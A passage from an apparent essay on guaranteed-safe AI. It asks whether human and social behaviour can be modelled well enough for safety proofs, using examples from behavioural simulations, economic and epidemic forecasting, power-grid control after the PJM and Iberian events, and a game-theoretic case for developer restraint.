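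These scores measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice given all the earlier ones. A world model often has to predict further ahead, without real choices to correct it. Suppose someone picks the same option 50 times and then switches to another for the next 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once after the first choice, but if it is fed its own predictions instead of the person's choices, it never predicts the switch.

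*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur for this failure. In one task, an option paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time after that. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing it after the switch. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players have to notice that an unstated rule has changed, Centaur made many more errors than people do. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better.

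The two groups disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, running by itself, earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not change with the number of turns left the way people's do. Both results may be right, because the groups measured different features of the behaviour. Even so, a simulation can match people on one statistic and miss a reaction that matters for safety.

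*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) raises a more general objection. Centaur reads a written account of an experiment and predicts how the account continues, so it can predict only behaviour that can be captured in words. This may be enough to predict how people respond to a chatbot's text, but probably not how a crowd moves when pushing towards an exit. By contrast, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) argues that theories based on Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to people, and compares such theories with ten experiments on humans. If this works more widely, an opaque predictor could help researchers find the readable theories that Worden wants.

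Other researchers simulate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives each person's interview and survey answers and predicts how that person answered other questions. Participants also answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent people's own answers are.

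| Method | Correct answers in a general social survey | Average error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On questions about attitudes, the interviews closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and predicting people's answers as consistently as people repeat them. They didn't help at all in the games, where people decided how to share or risk real money. There the simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most, which people often don't do. A model of customers in a bank run or patients in a shortage would need to predict decisions like those in the games.

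The simulated people were also too alike. The standard deviation of their survey answers was 0.87 times that of real people's answers. Even an error of this size matters greatly for rare reactions. If answers follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the average. In a simulation with the narrower spread, only about 1 in 3,500 would score that high, so such people would seem almost five times rarer than they are.

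### Forecasting the results of experiments

Safety specifications often concern the effects of an AI's actions, so a useful model has to predict the effect of an intervention. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasters. The later *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of its studies came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized their results.

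A correlation shows whether a model puts effects in the right order, but it doesn't measure their size. If every prediction is five times too large, the correlation is still perfect. When Park and colleagues repeated five experiments with their simulated people, the correlation was 0.92, but the simulation based on interviews and surveys overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Either figure could be quite different in another set of experiments, since there were only five.

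Making simulated answers more realistic doesn't reliably improve predictions. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found only a weak link between how closely simulated answers resemble real ones and how accurately the simulation predicts an intervention's effect. Choosing models and prompts for realism sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. The mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred behaviour from attitudes. Some of these errors may be fixable, since *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) reports that training on data from 210 experiments improved simulations of unseen studies.

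The strongest recent results come from asking a model to predict a treatment's effect directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was small, at 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

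The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for 80% intervals, which contained roughly 80% of results and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. This is very useful for policy advice, but about one result in five still fell outside the intervals, as expected, and a few papers with large prediction errors account for much of the mean squared error.

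It is possible to turn average accuracy into a bound without knowing anything else about the errors. For any distance $t$,

$$P(|\text{error}|\ge t)\ \le\ \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{t^2}.$$

To bring the right-hand side down to one in ten thousand with Astra's figure, $t$ has to be about 14.6 standard deviations. Typical effects in these papers are around 0.2, so the guarantee would be vacuous. Assuming bell-shaped errors would lower $t$ to about 0.6, but with the same mean squared error, the median error would then be nearly 0.1, about twice what Vivalt found. Astra's errors are usually smaller than a bell curve would imply, but occasionally much larger. Even the limit of 14.6 holds only if future experiments resemble those in the sample.

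### Economies and epidemics

Errors in predicting individuals can partly cancel out when added together, so an economy might be easier to predict than the people in it. Economists' standard forecasts either extrapolate from past relationships between variables such as growth and interest rates, or use equations that assume households and firms plan sensibly. An agent-based model instead simulates many separate households and firms that follow rules of thumb. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of Austria with millions of agents, and found that it could compete with both kinds of standard forecast on data it had not seen. This result makes detailed social models more credible, but matching standard economic forecasts is a low bar for a safety case.

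Economists also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey in which economists attach probabilities to their predictions. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident but were right 23% of the time.

A modeller could widen the ranges until they fitted past data, but the historical record is too short to support a strict bound. Seventy-five years of quarterly figures give 300 observations. If unemployment had stayed below an upper limit in all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a breach was below about 1% a quarter, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. That figure is a hundred times the limit in ARIA's sample specification. The calculation also assumes that the quarters are independent and that the economy of the 1950s is representative of today's.

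Epidemics produce data much faster, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many teams published weekly forecasts in a shared format. Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of American deaths from 2020 and 2021. A combination of many models was the most consistently accurate, but errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks ahead as at one week. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead. When the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, and hospitals most needed accurate forecasts, intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

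One reason is that people change their behaviour as an epidemic grows. Let $R$ be the number of people each infected person infects, and $D$ the number of deaths a day. A simple way to include caution is

$$R = \frac{R_0}{1+D/D_c},$$

where $R_0$ is the value before anyone becomes cautious and $D_c$ is the number of daily deaths at which people's caution halves it. If immunity is still negligible, the epidemic stops growing when $R=1$, which happens at $D=D_c(R_0-1)$. With $R_0=3$ and $D_c=50$, deaths level off at about 100 a day. If people need twice as many deaths to become equally cautious, deaths level off at 200. The biology is identical in the two cases, and early in the outbreak, when there are few deaths, the data can hardly distinguish them.

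Including behaviour in this way doesn't yet give reliably better forecasts. Nicolò Gozzi, Nicola Perra and Alessandro Vespignani compared three models with behavioural feedback, using the first COVID-19 wave in nine places. One model used data on people's movements, and the other two used equations for how people respond. None was best overall. One of the models without movement data often did as well as or better than the model with it, so movement data didn't remove the need for a theory of how people react.

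### When a new policy changes the pattern

A model can fit the past well and still fail once someone acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic policy models in 1976. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship that held under one policy can disappear under another.

Suppose unemployment follows

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation}),$$

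with everything in per cent. For years people expect inflation of 2%, and it varies randomly around that figure. When it happens to be 4%, unemployment is 4%, because firms mistake the general rise in prices for higher demand and hire more workers. An economist who looks only at the data concludes that inflation of 4% would buy a permanent fall in unemployment. The government adopts that target. People soon expect 4%, the difference in the bracket disappears, and unemployment returns to 5%.

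Lucas's remedy was to model the things a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what firms can produce, and to work out the new behaviour from those. In the example, an economist who knew the whole equation would have predicted the result. But the modeller has to identify the stable parts correctly, and the games in Park and colleagues' study suggest that people don't simply want to earn as much as possible.

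This matters for GSAI because putting a powerful AI in charge of prices or deliveries is itself a new policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, warns that prediction alone can be a poor guide when reasoning about hypothetical actions or changing conditions. Experiments help because they show what an action causes, but most treat a small number of people. A training course may help a thousand people find jobs, but if a million people take it, they may compete for the same jobs.

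### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Sometimes publishing the prediction is enough to change behaviour, even if nobody changes a policy. Suppose a hospital's website predicts the waiting time in its emergency department. If it predicts no wait, nobody stays away and people wait 180 minutes. Each minute of predicted waiting puts some people off and shortens the real wait by $b$ minutes, so that

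$$\text{real wait}=180-b\times\text{forecast}.$$

The website uses each day's real wait as its forecast for the next day, and it begins with a forecast of 100 minutes.

| How strongly people react | Real wait in minutes, days 1 to 5 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| $b=0.5$ | 130, 115, 123, 119, 121 | Settles at 120 |
| $b=1$ | 80, 100, 80, 100, 80 | Alternates for ever |
| $b=1.2$ | 60, 108, 50, 120, 37 | Swings grow until the department is alternately empty and full |

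When $b$ is below 1, each error is smaller than the one before, and the forecast converges to the correct value. When $b$ is above 1, each correction the website makes leads to a larger error. A forecaster who knew $b$ could immediately publish $180/(1+b)$, which would be correct in all three cases. But learning $b$ requires experiments on patients, and $b$ may rise as more people come to trust the website.

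Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this problem "performative prediction" in 2020 and found a general condition for repeated retraining to settle. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data shift when the model changes. The condition also involves the function that scores the model's errors, through its minimum curvature $\gamma$ and a limit $\beta$ on how quickly its slope can change. Retraining converges if

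$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared errors, as in the hospital example, the right-hand side is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is $b$. Beyond that limit, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Loops can also have several resting points when people's reactions have thresholds, as with the self-fulfilling forecasts about a bank.

A loop can settle and still be unsafe. The hospital's forecast of 120 minutes is perfectly accurate, but some of the people who stayed at home may have needed a doctor. The model's data would show shorter queues and no forecast errors. A specification about patients' health would also need data on the people who stayed at home.

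If the department can safely handle the number of patients that causes a 180-minute wait, no forecast in this example can bring in more patients than it can safely handle, whatever $b$ is. An engineer can prove this without knowing whether the loop settles. The proof covers only the queue, not the people who stay away.

### Which social quantities can be bounded

The evidence supports roughly these limits:

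| Quantity | Horizon | What the bound relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals from a bank, or votes in an election | Any | Accounts or laws that cap the total, if somebody enforces them |
| Number of 15-year-olds in a country | Ten years or so | Most have already been born, though migration needs a margin |
| A drug's weekly orders, or a region's electricity use | Days to weeks | Many people deciding separately |
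| Average effect of an intervention that researchers have tested | Until conditions change | Similar people and a similar scale |
| Infections | A week or two, and not when a wave is beginning | Recent data and steady behaviour |
| Inflation or unemployment | A rough range for a few quarters | No change in policy and no large shock |
| One person's reaction or life course | None that is both strict and useful | Only limits on what the person is able to do |

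The ranges for infections and the economy are for planning and are not one-in-ten-thousand bounds. There have been too few comparable infection waves or recessions to check a bound that strict. The first row is different because it doesn't depend on forecasting.

A gatekeeper could combine the two kinds of limit. In the earlier example of a million patients who order a drug, 102,000 packs were enough for an ordinary week. If a monitor detects orders rising together, the gatekeeper could limit each patient to one pack, so the pharmacies would need at most a million packs, however frightened people became. The pharmacies would have to be able to get the other 898,000 packs in time. If they couldn't, the gatekeeper would have to decide who goes without, and the proof would need a model of which patients can safely wait.

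## Can an electricity grid be modelled without its users?

Electricity grids are the usual example of a system that an AI could run safely without a theory of people. A grid has millions of users, but a verifier may only need to know their total demand, as with patients who order a drug. That total is easy to predict as long as people act for separate reasons, but it becomes much harder to predict when they act for the same reason.

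### Frequency and inertia

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Large generators across the grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the extra energy comes from the spinning generators, which slows them and lowers the frequency. An engineer can detect the gap between supply and demand by measuring the frequency at any socket.

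The more energy the spinning machines hold, the more slowly the frequency changes. Engineers describe this with the inertia constant $H$, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the grid's full rated power $S$. The stored energy is $HS$ at the normal frequency $f_0$ and grows with the square of the frequency. A sudden shortage $\Delta P$ therefore changes the frequency at first by

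$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P\, f_0}{2HS}.$$

On a 30 GW grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, an unexpected shortage of 1,500 MW (1.5 GW) makes the frequency fall at first by

$$\frac{1.5\times 50}{2\times 4\times 30}\approx 0.31\ \text{Hz per second}.$$

Solar and wind plants provide little inertia, so this rate tends to rise as they replace older power stations. Halving $H$ doubles it.

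*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) notes that a frequency deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can trigger protective switches and start a chain of disconnections. A frequency falling at 0.31 Hz per second reaches that limit in 1.6 seconds, before any human operator could act, so automatic reserves have to make up the shortfall. If the reserves grow steadily from zero to 1,500 MW over $T$ seconds, the frequency falls by about $0.31\times T/2$ Hz in total, so they must reach full power within 3.2 seconds to keep the fall within 0.5 Hz.

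### Controllers with proofs

A grid's world model represents customers as a load that can vary within some range, alongside equations for the generators and the lines. The specification might require the frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of normal and the voltage within 5% of normal at every point. According to Albustami and colleagues, engineers now check controllers against such limits almost entirely by simulating a handful of possible failures, which leaves other failures unchecked.

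Their own method has two parts. A safety filter sits between an ordinary controller and the grid, and changes the controller's commands only when the grid comes close to a limit. For frequency, let $x$ be the deviation from normal in hertz and let $h = 0.5^2 - x^2$, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. In the simplest type of filter, the commands must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

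so the frequency has to approach a limit more and more slowly. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a frequency that is already 0.4 Hz too low may fall by at most 0.11 Hz per second. In the example of the 1,500 MW shortage, the filter would need at least 960 MW of extra power by that point to slow the fall from 0.31 to 0.11. If the plants under its control cannot supply that much, the filter fails.

The second part is a proof that the filter will not run into this problem. Before the system goes into use, a program calculates a set that contains every state the grid could reach under every permitted pattern of load. If the whole set lies inside the limits, the grid is safe for all those patterns, including ones nobody simulated. Albustami and colleagues applied the method to two standard test networks. The larger has 39 buses (points where lines, generators and customers meet), while a national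 grid has thousands. Earlier proofs of this type covered networks of up to about 30 buses and did not include a real-time safety filter.

The proof assumes that loads stay within a fixed range and change smoothly, without sudden jumps and no faster than a set limit. It covers only the periods between events such as a device switching off or reaching the end of its range, and many blackouts consist largely of such events.

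Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, trained neural networks to steady a small diesel and wind grid with 33 nodes. An optimiser first worked out good responses to many sampled disturbances, and the networks learned to imitate them. The training also had to satisfy a mathematical condition, that some quantity

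$$V(x)=x^{\top}Px$$

falls at every step, where $x$ now stands for the whole state of the grid, measured from balance. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function, and it works like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If it always falls, the grid settles back into balance.

This proves that a simplified model of the grid recovers from a disturbance, but the frequency could still go outside its limits while it recovers. Kamal and colleagues used simulation to check whether the frequency stays within those limits. They too assume that sudden changes in load stay within a known range.

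Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. The hope is that AI will find certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which are hard to discover but can be checked by a small, trusted program. Given how fast AI has improved at proofs, proofs for grids much larger than 39 buses may soon be feasible. Someone would still have to set the permitted range for the load, which depends on how customers use electricity.

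### Half a million homes

Suppose 500,000 homes each have a 3 kW load, such as a car charger, and each load is on with probability one half. The total averages 750 MW. If the households choose independently, its standard deviation is

$$3\ \text{kW}\times\sqrt{500{,}000\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}\approx 1{,}060\ \text{kW},$$

or about 1 MW. The chance that the total is more than six standard deviations (about 6 MW) from its average is roughly two in a billion. A reserve of 6 MW would therefore easily meet a limit of one in ten thousand.

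Now suppose every charger follows the same app, which switches them all on when the price drops. Each charger is still on half the time, and the average is still 750 MW. An engineer who studied the households one at a time would find no difference. But the total is now either zero or 1,500 MW, and it can jump between them instantly.

| Homes that follow one app | Sudden change to plan for | Initial change in frequency | Time to reach 0.5 Hz with no response |
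|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 MW | 0.001 Hz per second | 6 minutes |
| 50,000 | 150 MW | 0.03 Hz per second | 16 seconds |
| 250,000 | 750 MW | 0.16 Hz per second | 3.2 seconds |
| 500,000 | 1,500 MW | 0.31 Hz per second | 1.6 seconds |

Averaging over people works only in the first row. A model fitted before the app existed would understate the necessary reserve by a factor of more than 200. An AI that balances the grid could also cause the problem, because a price signal is one of the easiest ways to shift demand. The more households respond to the signal, the more useful it is to the AI and the less accurate the assumption that they act independently.

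The engineer can still bound the jump without predicting how households respond to prices. There are 500,000 chargers and each draws at most 3 kW, so the jump can never exceed 1,500 MW. Covering it would take that much fast reserve, or 5% of the grid's capacity. That is expensive but realistic, since large grids already hold reserves against the sudden loss of their biggest power station. If five million homes used the app, the bound would still be correct, but covering the jump would take 15,000 MW of reserve, half the grid's capacity, which nobody could afford.

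A cheaper solution is to make the chargers independent again. If each one waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to the app, an average of about 830 switch on each second, adding 2.5 MW. Ordinary power stations can follow a change that slow. Britain's 2021 smart-charging regulations already require this kind of random delay in new home chargers. The engineer then relies on a random number generator, which anyone can inspect, instead of people's habits. But a faulty software update could remove the delay from every charger at once, so the proof must also cover updates.

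### Data centres that disconnect together

On 22 July 2026, large customers in northern Virginia caused a much bigger jump. The grid there is run by PJM, whose area covers all or part of 13 American states. A high-voltage line failed, and protective switches isolated it as intended. Nearby data centres responded to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power, which took 2,970 MW of demand off the grid. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused more data centres to disconnect and removed another 1,099 MW. PJM puts the total loss of demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history.

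The grid coped well. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz and that PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. But PJM's area had a load of almost 100 GW at the time and shares its frequency with most of eastern North America. On the smaller 30 GW grid in the example, losing 3,800 MW of load would initially raise the frequency by 0.79 Hz per second.

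An earlier loss in the same part of Virginia shows that separate customers can disconnect together. In July 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counted about 60 separate loads, of 2 to 85 MW each. If each load independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance of disconnecting, the chance of all 60 disconnecting together would be $10^{-120}$.

They weren't independent, because many of them followed similar rules. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, a typical rule was to switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute and stay on it until someone switched back by hand. Equipment on the failed line kept trying to reconnect it, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. Under this rule, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and stayed off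 for hours. Each owner had a sensible reason to protect its computers. NERC notes that planners had prepared for losing large amounts of generation, but not for losing so much load at once.

A conservative bound would have covered the 2026 event only if the engineer had chosen it the right way. The two largest earlier losses in that area were about 1,500 MW each. An engineer who doubled the worst recorded loss for safety would have planned for 3,000 MW, less than the actual loss. Figures from Dominion Energy, the local utility, in Wharton's presentation put the maximum load of the two affected clusters at about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. A model that let all of that load disconnect at once would have allowed for about 6,400 MW, more than enough to cover the event.

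To use that bound, PJM would need to be able to cut generation quickly by 6,400 MW, or about 6% of its load that morning. This is often easier than finding extra power, because running plants can usually produce less. PJM would also need equipment to hold the voltage down, since high voltage caused the second wave. A proof like the one by Albustami and colleagues would not apply, because it assumes that loads do not jump.

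Regulators could instead require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, so that a much smaller bound would hold. America's federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit its first standards for these loads by 31 December 2026. Those standards will require better data on how data centres respond to disturbances, but NERC doesn't expect to set minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027. Until then, the staff who choose these settings may be the people a grid model most needs to cover. Their choices are written down in software, which makes them far easier to model than a household's reaction to a price.

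### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, about 55 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and finds several interacting causes. The main problem was high voltage. Frequency is almost the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. They do this with reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage.

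*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that power and voltage began to swing up and down about half an hour before the blackout. The controls of a single solar or wind plant caused the first set of swings. The second was a known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power). These measures stopped the swings but raised the voltage.

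Shortly after 12:32, solar and wind plants began to disconnect. They had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain lost 355, 727 and then 928 MW of generation within about 20 seconds, and the system collapsed within another ten. Automatic equipment disconnected customers to save the grid, as it should when generation is short, but this raised the voltage again. Bialek adds that the blackout would have happened even if no customers had been disconnected.

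The behaviour of companies and their engineers mattered in the blackout, while Spanish households did nothing unusual that day. Conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the operator had asked for, and Spanish rules set no penalty for this. Some plants had protective switches set to act at lower voltages than the rules allowed. In its daily planning, Red Eléctrica (2025) had assumed that every plant would meet its obligations. A verifier that used the same assumption could have produced a valid proof that morning, and the blackout would still have happened.

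More reserve generation would not have prevented this failure. Bialek says that Spain had enough inertia and was never short of power. An AI given a specification that mentioned only frequency would have monitored the wrong quantity until the last few seconds. To represent the failure, the model would have had to include voltage and allow for plants that break the rules.

Part of that would have been cheap. Ten conventional plants were controlling voltage in Spain that day, after one of the usual plants dropped out following a fire. A planner who counts on each plant for only three quarters of the reactive power it is required to supply would need 14 plants to get the full contribution of ten. ENTSO-E also found that only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest by hand in time. Automatic switches would have helped, and so would letting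 solar and wind plants control voltage, as they already did in Portugal. These measures cost money, but they don't require thousands of megawatts of spare generation.

However, a modeller might not have known how much misbehaviour to allow. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage. After almost a year of work, the experts still could not establish why many of the plants had disconnected. A model that lets any number of plants disconnect for any reason would have covered the event, but no grid can survive the loss of all its plants, so such a model could not support a useful guarantee.

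Verification looks promising here for a more modest task, checking each proposed measure against both frequency and voltage limits. The measures against the swings followed a protocol agreed between the French and Spanish operators, and their effect on voltage follows from known physics, so a verifier could have warned that the margin was shrinking. It would have needed some assumptions about the plants, but a warning is useful even if those are rough. Red Eléctrica denies that it was at fault, and in April 2026 Spain's regulator opened investigations into both the operator and the power companies.

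### Markets

Trading can synchronise power stations just as an app can synchronise chargers. When the price of electricity falls below zero, solar farm owners have to pay to produce, and because they see the same price at the same minute, they have a reason to stop at the same time. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the expert panel warned that rapid cuts in solar output after negative prices can abruptly change how power flows through the grid. Three minutes before the blackout, the frequency changed abruptly by about 0.05 Hz. EPRI (2025), an American research institute, thought a new trading interval might have caused the change. It might also have come from plants that the operator had ordered to cut back or that had disconnected.

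A rule that makes every plant change its output gradually would deal with most of this, whatever the owners want. Strategic bidding is harder to control. Suppose a company owns 6 GW of the power stations on the 30 GW grid and can raise the price by withholding some of their output. If the model allows for the company withholding all 6 GW, the operator needs another 6 GW in reserve. If a contract fines the company heavily for withholding more than 300 MW, the operator might plan for only 300 MW. That saves 5.7 GW of reserve but relies on the claim about human behaviour that the fine will deter the company. Spain's experience suggests at least that nobody should rely on an obligation that carries no penalty.

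The Spanish regulator CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) suggests that years of increasingly complex market reform may have taken attention away from the physical operation of the grid. It also says that higher midday demand would have loaded the lines more heavily and kept the voltage steadier. So customers' electricity use affected the grid's safety even though customers did not cause the blackout.

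### Sabotage and power cuts

Operators usually plan for the loss of any single line or power station, but a saboteur can attack several at once. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A computer can check all the pairs and perhaps, with clever methods, all the sets of three, but no affordable reserve will cover an attacker who can destroy twenty lines. The engineer therefore has to assume a limit on what an attacker can do. Setting that limit means judging how many people might take part and what they could reach, but it doesn't require a theory of their motives.

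The same is true of an attack through software. A hacker who controls the app for the 500,000 chargers can cause a jump of 1,500 MW, which the reserve for a single price signal would cover. But the hacker could also switch the chargers on and off repeatedly, and reserves for one jump might not be enough. Hardware that limits how often a charger can switch, and that the app cannot change, would prevent this.

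A power cut can also stop customers' loads from being independent of one another. Normally half of the 500,000 loads are on at any time. After several hours without power, nearly every car needs charging and nearly every water heater is cold, so when the power returns almost all of them switch on, and demand is 1,500 MW instead of the usual 750. Operators can avoid this by reconnecting one district at a time and assuming that everything in it will come on. With ten districts of 50,000 homes, no single step adds more than 150 MW, however people react, but the last district has to wait longer for power.

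The specification is a harder problem. An AI could keep the frequency perfect by cutting off customers whenever supply was short, and a proof about frequency would still hold, so the specification also needs to limit how many customers may lose power and for how long. If the specification is to cover harm as well, the model has to include what happens to the people who lose power. Someone with an oxygen machine at home may have a charged battery, or a neighbour who will drive them to hospital, or neither. Engineers can protect known hospitals and registered patients with a priority list, but they can't prove that nobody else will come to harm.

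An electricity grid can be modelled without modelling its users' minds if the specification covers only frequency and voltage, and if there is a physical or enforceable limit on how much can change at once. The model must still include what power companies and large customers have set their equipment to do.

### Supply chains and clinical trials

Supply chains give people more time to respond than grids do. A stock of medicine plays much the same role as inertia, but it lasts for days instead of seconds. If a hospital holds four days' supply and demand suddenly doubles while deliveries continue as usual, the stock runs out after four days, which leaves time for someone to notice and limit each patient's order. But supply chains have no equivalent of grid frequency, which an engineer can use to measure the imbalance at any socket. A hospital manager can't see how much stock other hospitals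 hold and may respond to a rumour by ordering more.

In a clinical trial, averages can predict how many patients will leave for personal reasons, but a news report about a side effect could make half the patients leave in a week. Software can still guarantee that nobody receives more than the permitted dose, however many patients stay. But if the patients who feel worst are the most likely to leave, the drug will look safer than it is, and recruiting twice as many patients will make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

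## Would narrow guarantees make society safer?

If nobody can model a society well enough for a proof, guarantees will cover firewalls, power grids and delivery schedules, but not most of what AI does through conversation, markets and politics. Dalrymple hoped in 2024 that even these narrow guarantees would lead rival developers to agree on restraint. Ammann now puts more weight on defences that work without an agreement.

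### The agreement ARIA hoped for

In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), Dalrymple imagines that the developers of the most powerful AI agree to use it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems have helped them build good enough defences against rogue AI. Everyone could then safely drop the restriction. The developers would give up much of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime, but he thought they could rationally accept this if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the guaranteed systems produced more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value.

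Dalrymple supported this with a simple game between two players, who could be countries or companies. Each chooses guaranteed AI or ordinary AI. Winning the race with ordinary AI that causes no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. Ordinary AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and guaranteed AI has a 0.6% chance. A player who chooses guaranteed AI when the rival chooses ordinary AI has only a 5% chance of winning the race. A player who loses to ordinary AI gets a tenth of the winner's value, but one who loses to guaranteed AI gets at least 99% of it, because Dalrymple assumes that its builders would share the benefits.

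Waiting also has a cost. If guaranteed AI yields a fraction $\alpha_0$ of ordinary AI's value for $T$ years and the full value afterwards, the fraction of the total that it keeps is

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T,$$

where $\gamma = 1/1.0533$ discounts each year by the American interest rate at the time. For the result he hoped ARIA's programme would lead to, Dalrymple set $\alpha_0$ at 16.9% and $T$ at 10 years, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.66. A player can then expect these payoffs:

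| | Rival chooses guaranteed AI | Rival chooses ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses ordinary AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Most of the 0.51 comes from a 95% chance of winning the race multiplied by a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. The player does best to match the rival's choice, so an agreement to choose guaranteed AI and a race with ordinary AI are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect.

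### What changes the result

With Dalrymple's other figures, mutual restraint is stable roughly when

$$\alpha > 1-p,$$

where $p$ is the chance that ordinary AI causes an accident. A player who breaks the agreement will almost certainly win the race and get the full value unless there is an accident, so restraint has to be worth more than that gamble. The table shows the smallest $\alpha_0$ that makes restraint stable.

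| Length of the wait | Accident risk 50% | Accident risk 25% | Accident risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 10 years | 0% | 40% | 78% |
| 15 years | 9% | 55% | 83% |
| 20 years | 23% | 63% | 86% |

Dalrymple chose 50% to express minimal confidence either way, not as an estimate from evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would want guaranteed AI to yield 78% of ordinary AI's value during a ten-year wait, and a programme limited to grids and supply chains is unlikely to yield that much. The argument therefore works mainly for people who already think ordinary AI is very dangerous, though it works better for people who care more about the distant future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, Dalrymple's hoped-for result makes restraint stable for any accident risk above about 9%, instead of 34%.

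The 5% makes little difference. At an accident risk of 50%, restraint is stable for a wait of up to 14 years if guaranteed AI yields 5%, and up to 13 years if it yields nothing. At this interest rate, about half of all future value comes after the first 13 years. So this argument could hold even if no guarantee ever covered a chatbot.

The length of the wait matters much more, and it may depend on modelling society. The wait ends only when defences against rogue AI are good enough. If a rogue AI could do its damage by persuading people or manipulating markets, verified firewalls would not be enough to end the wait.

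The 0.6% figure for guaranteed AI also assumes that the guarantees cover the harms that matter. Suppose they miss so many social harms that the real figure is 20%. Under Dalrymple's hoped-for conditions, restraint would still be stable, because it remains stable up to about 24%. So players could have good reason to keep an agreement that leaves them in considerable danger.

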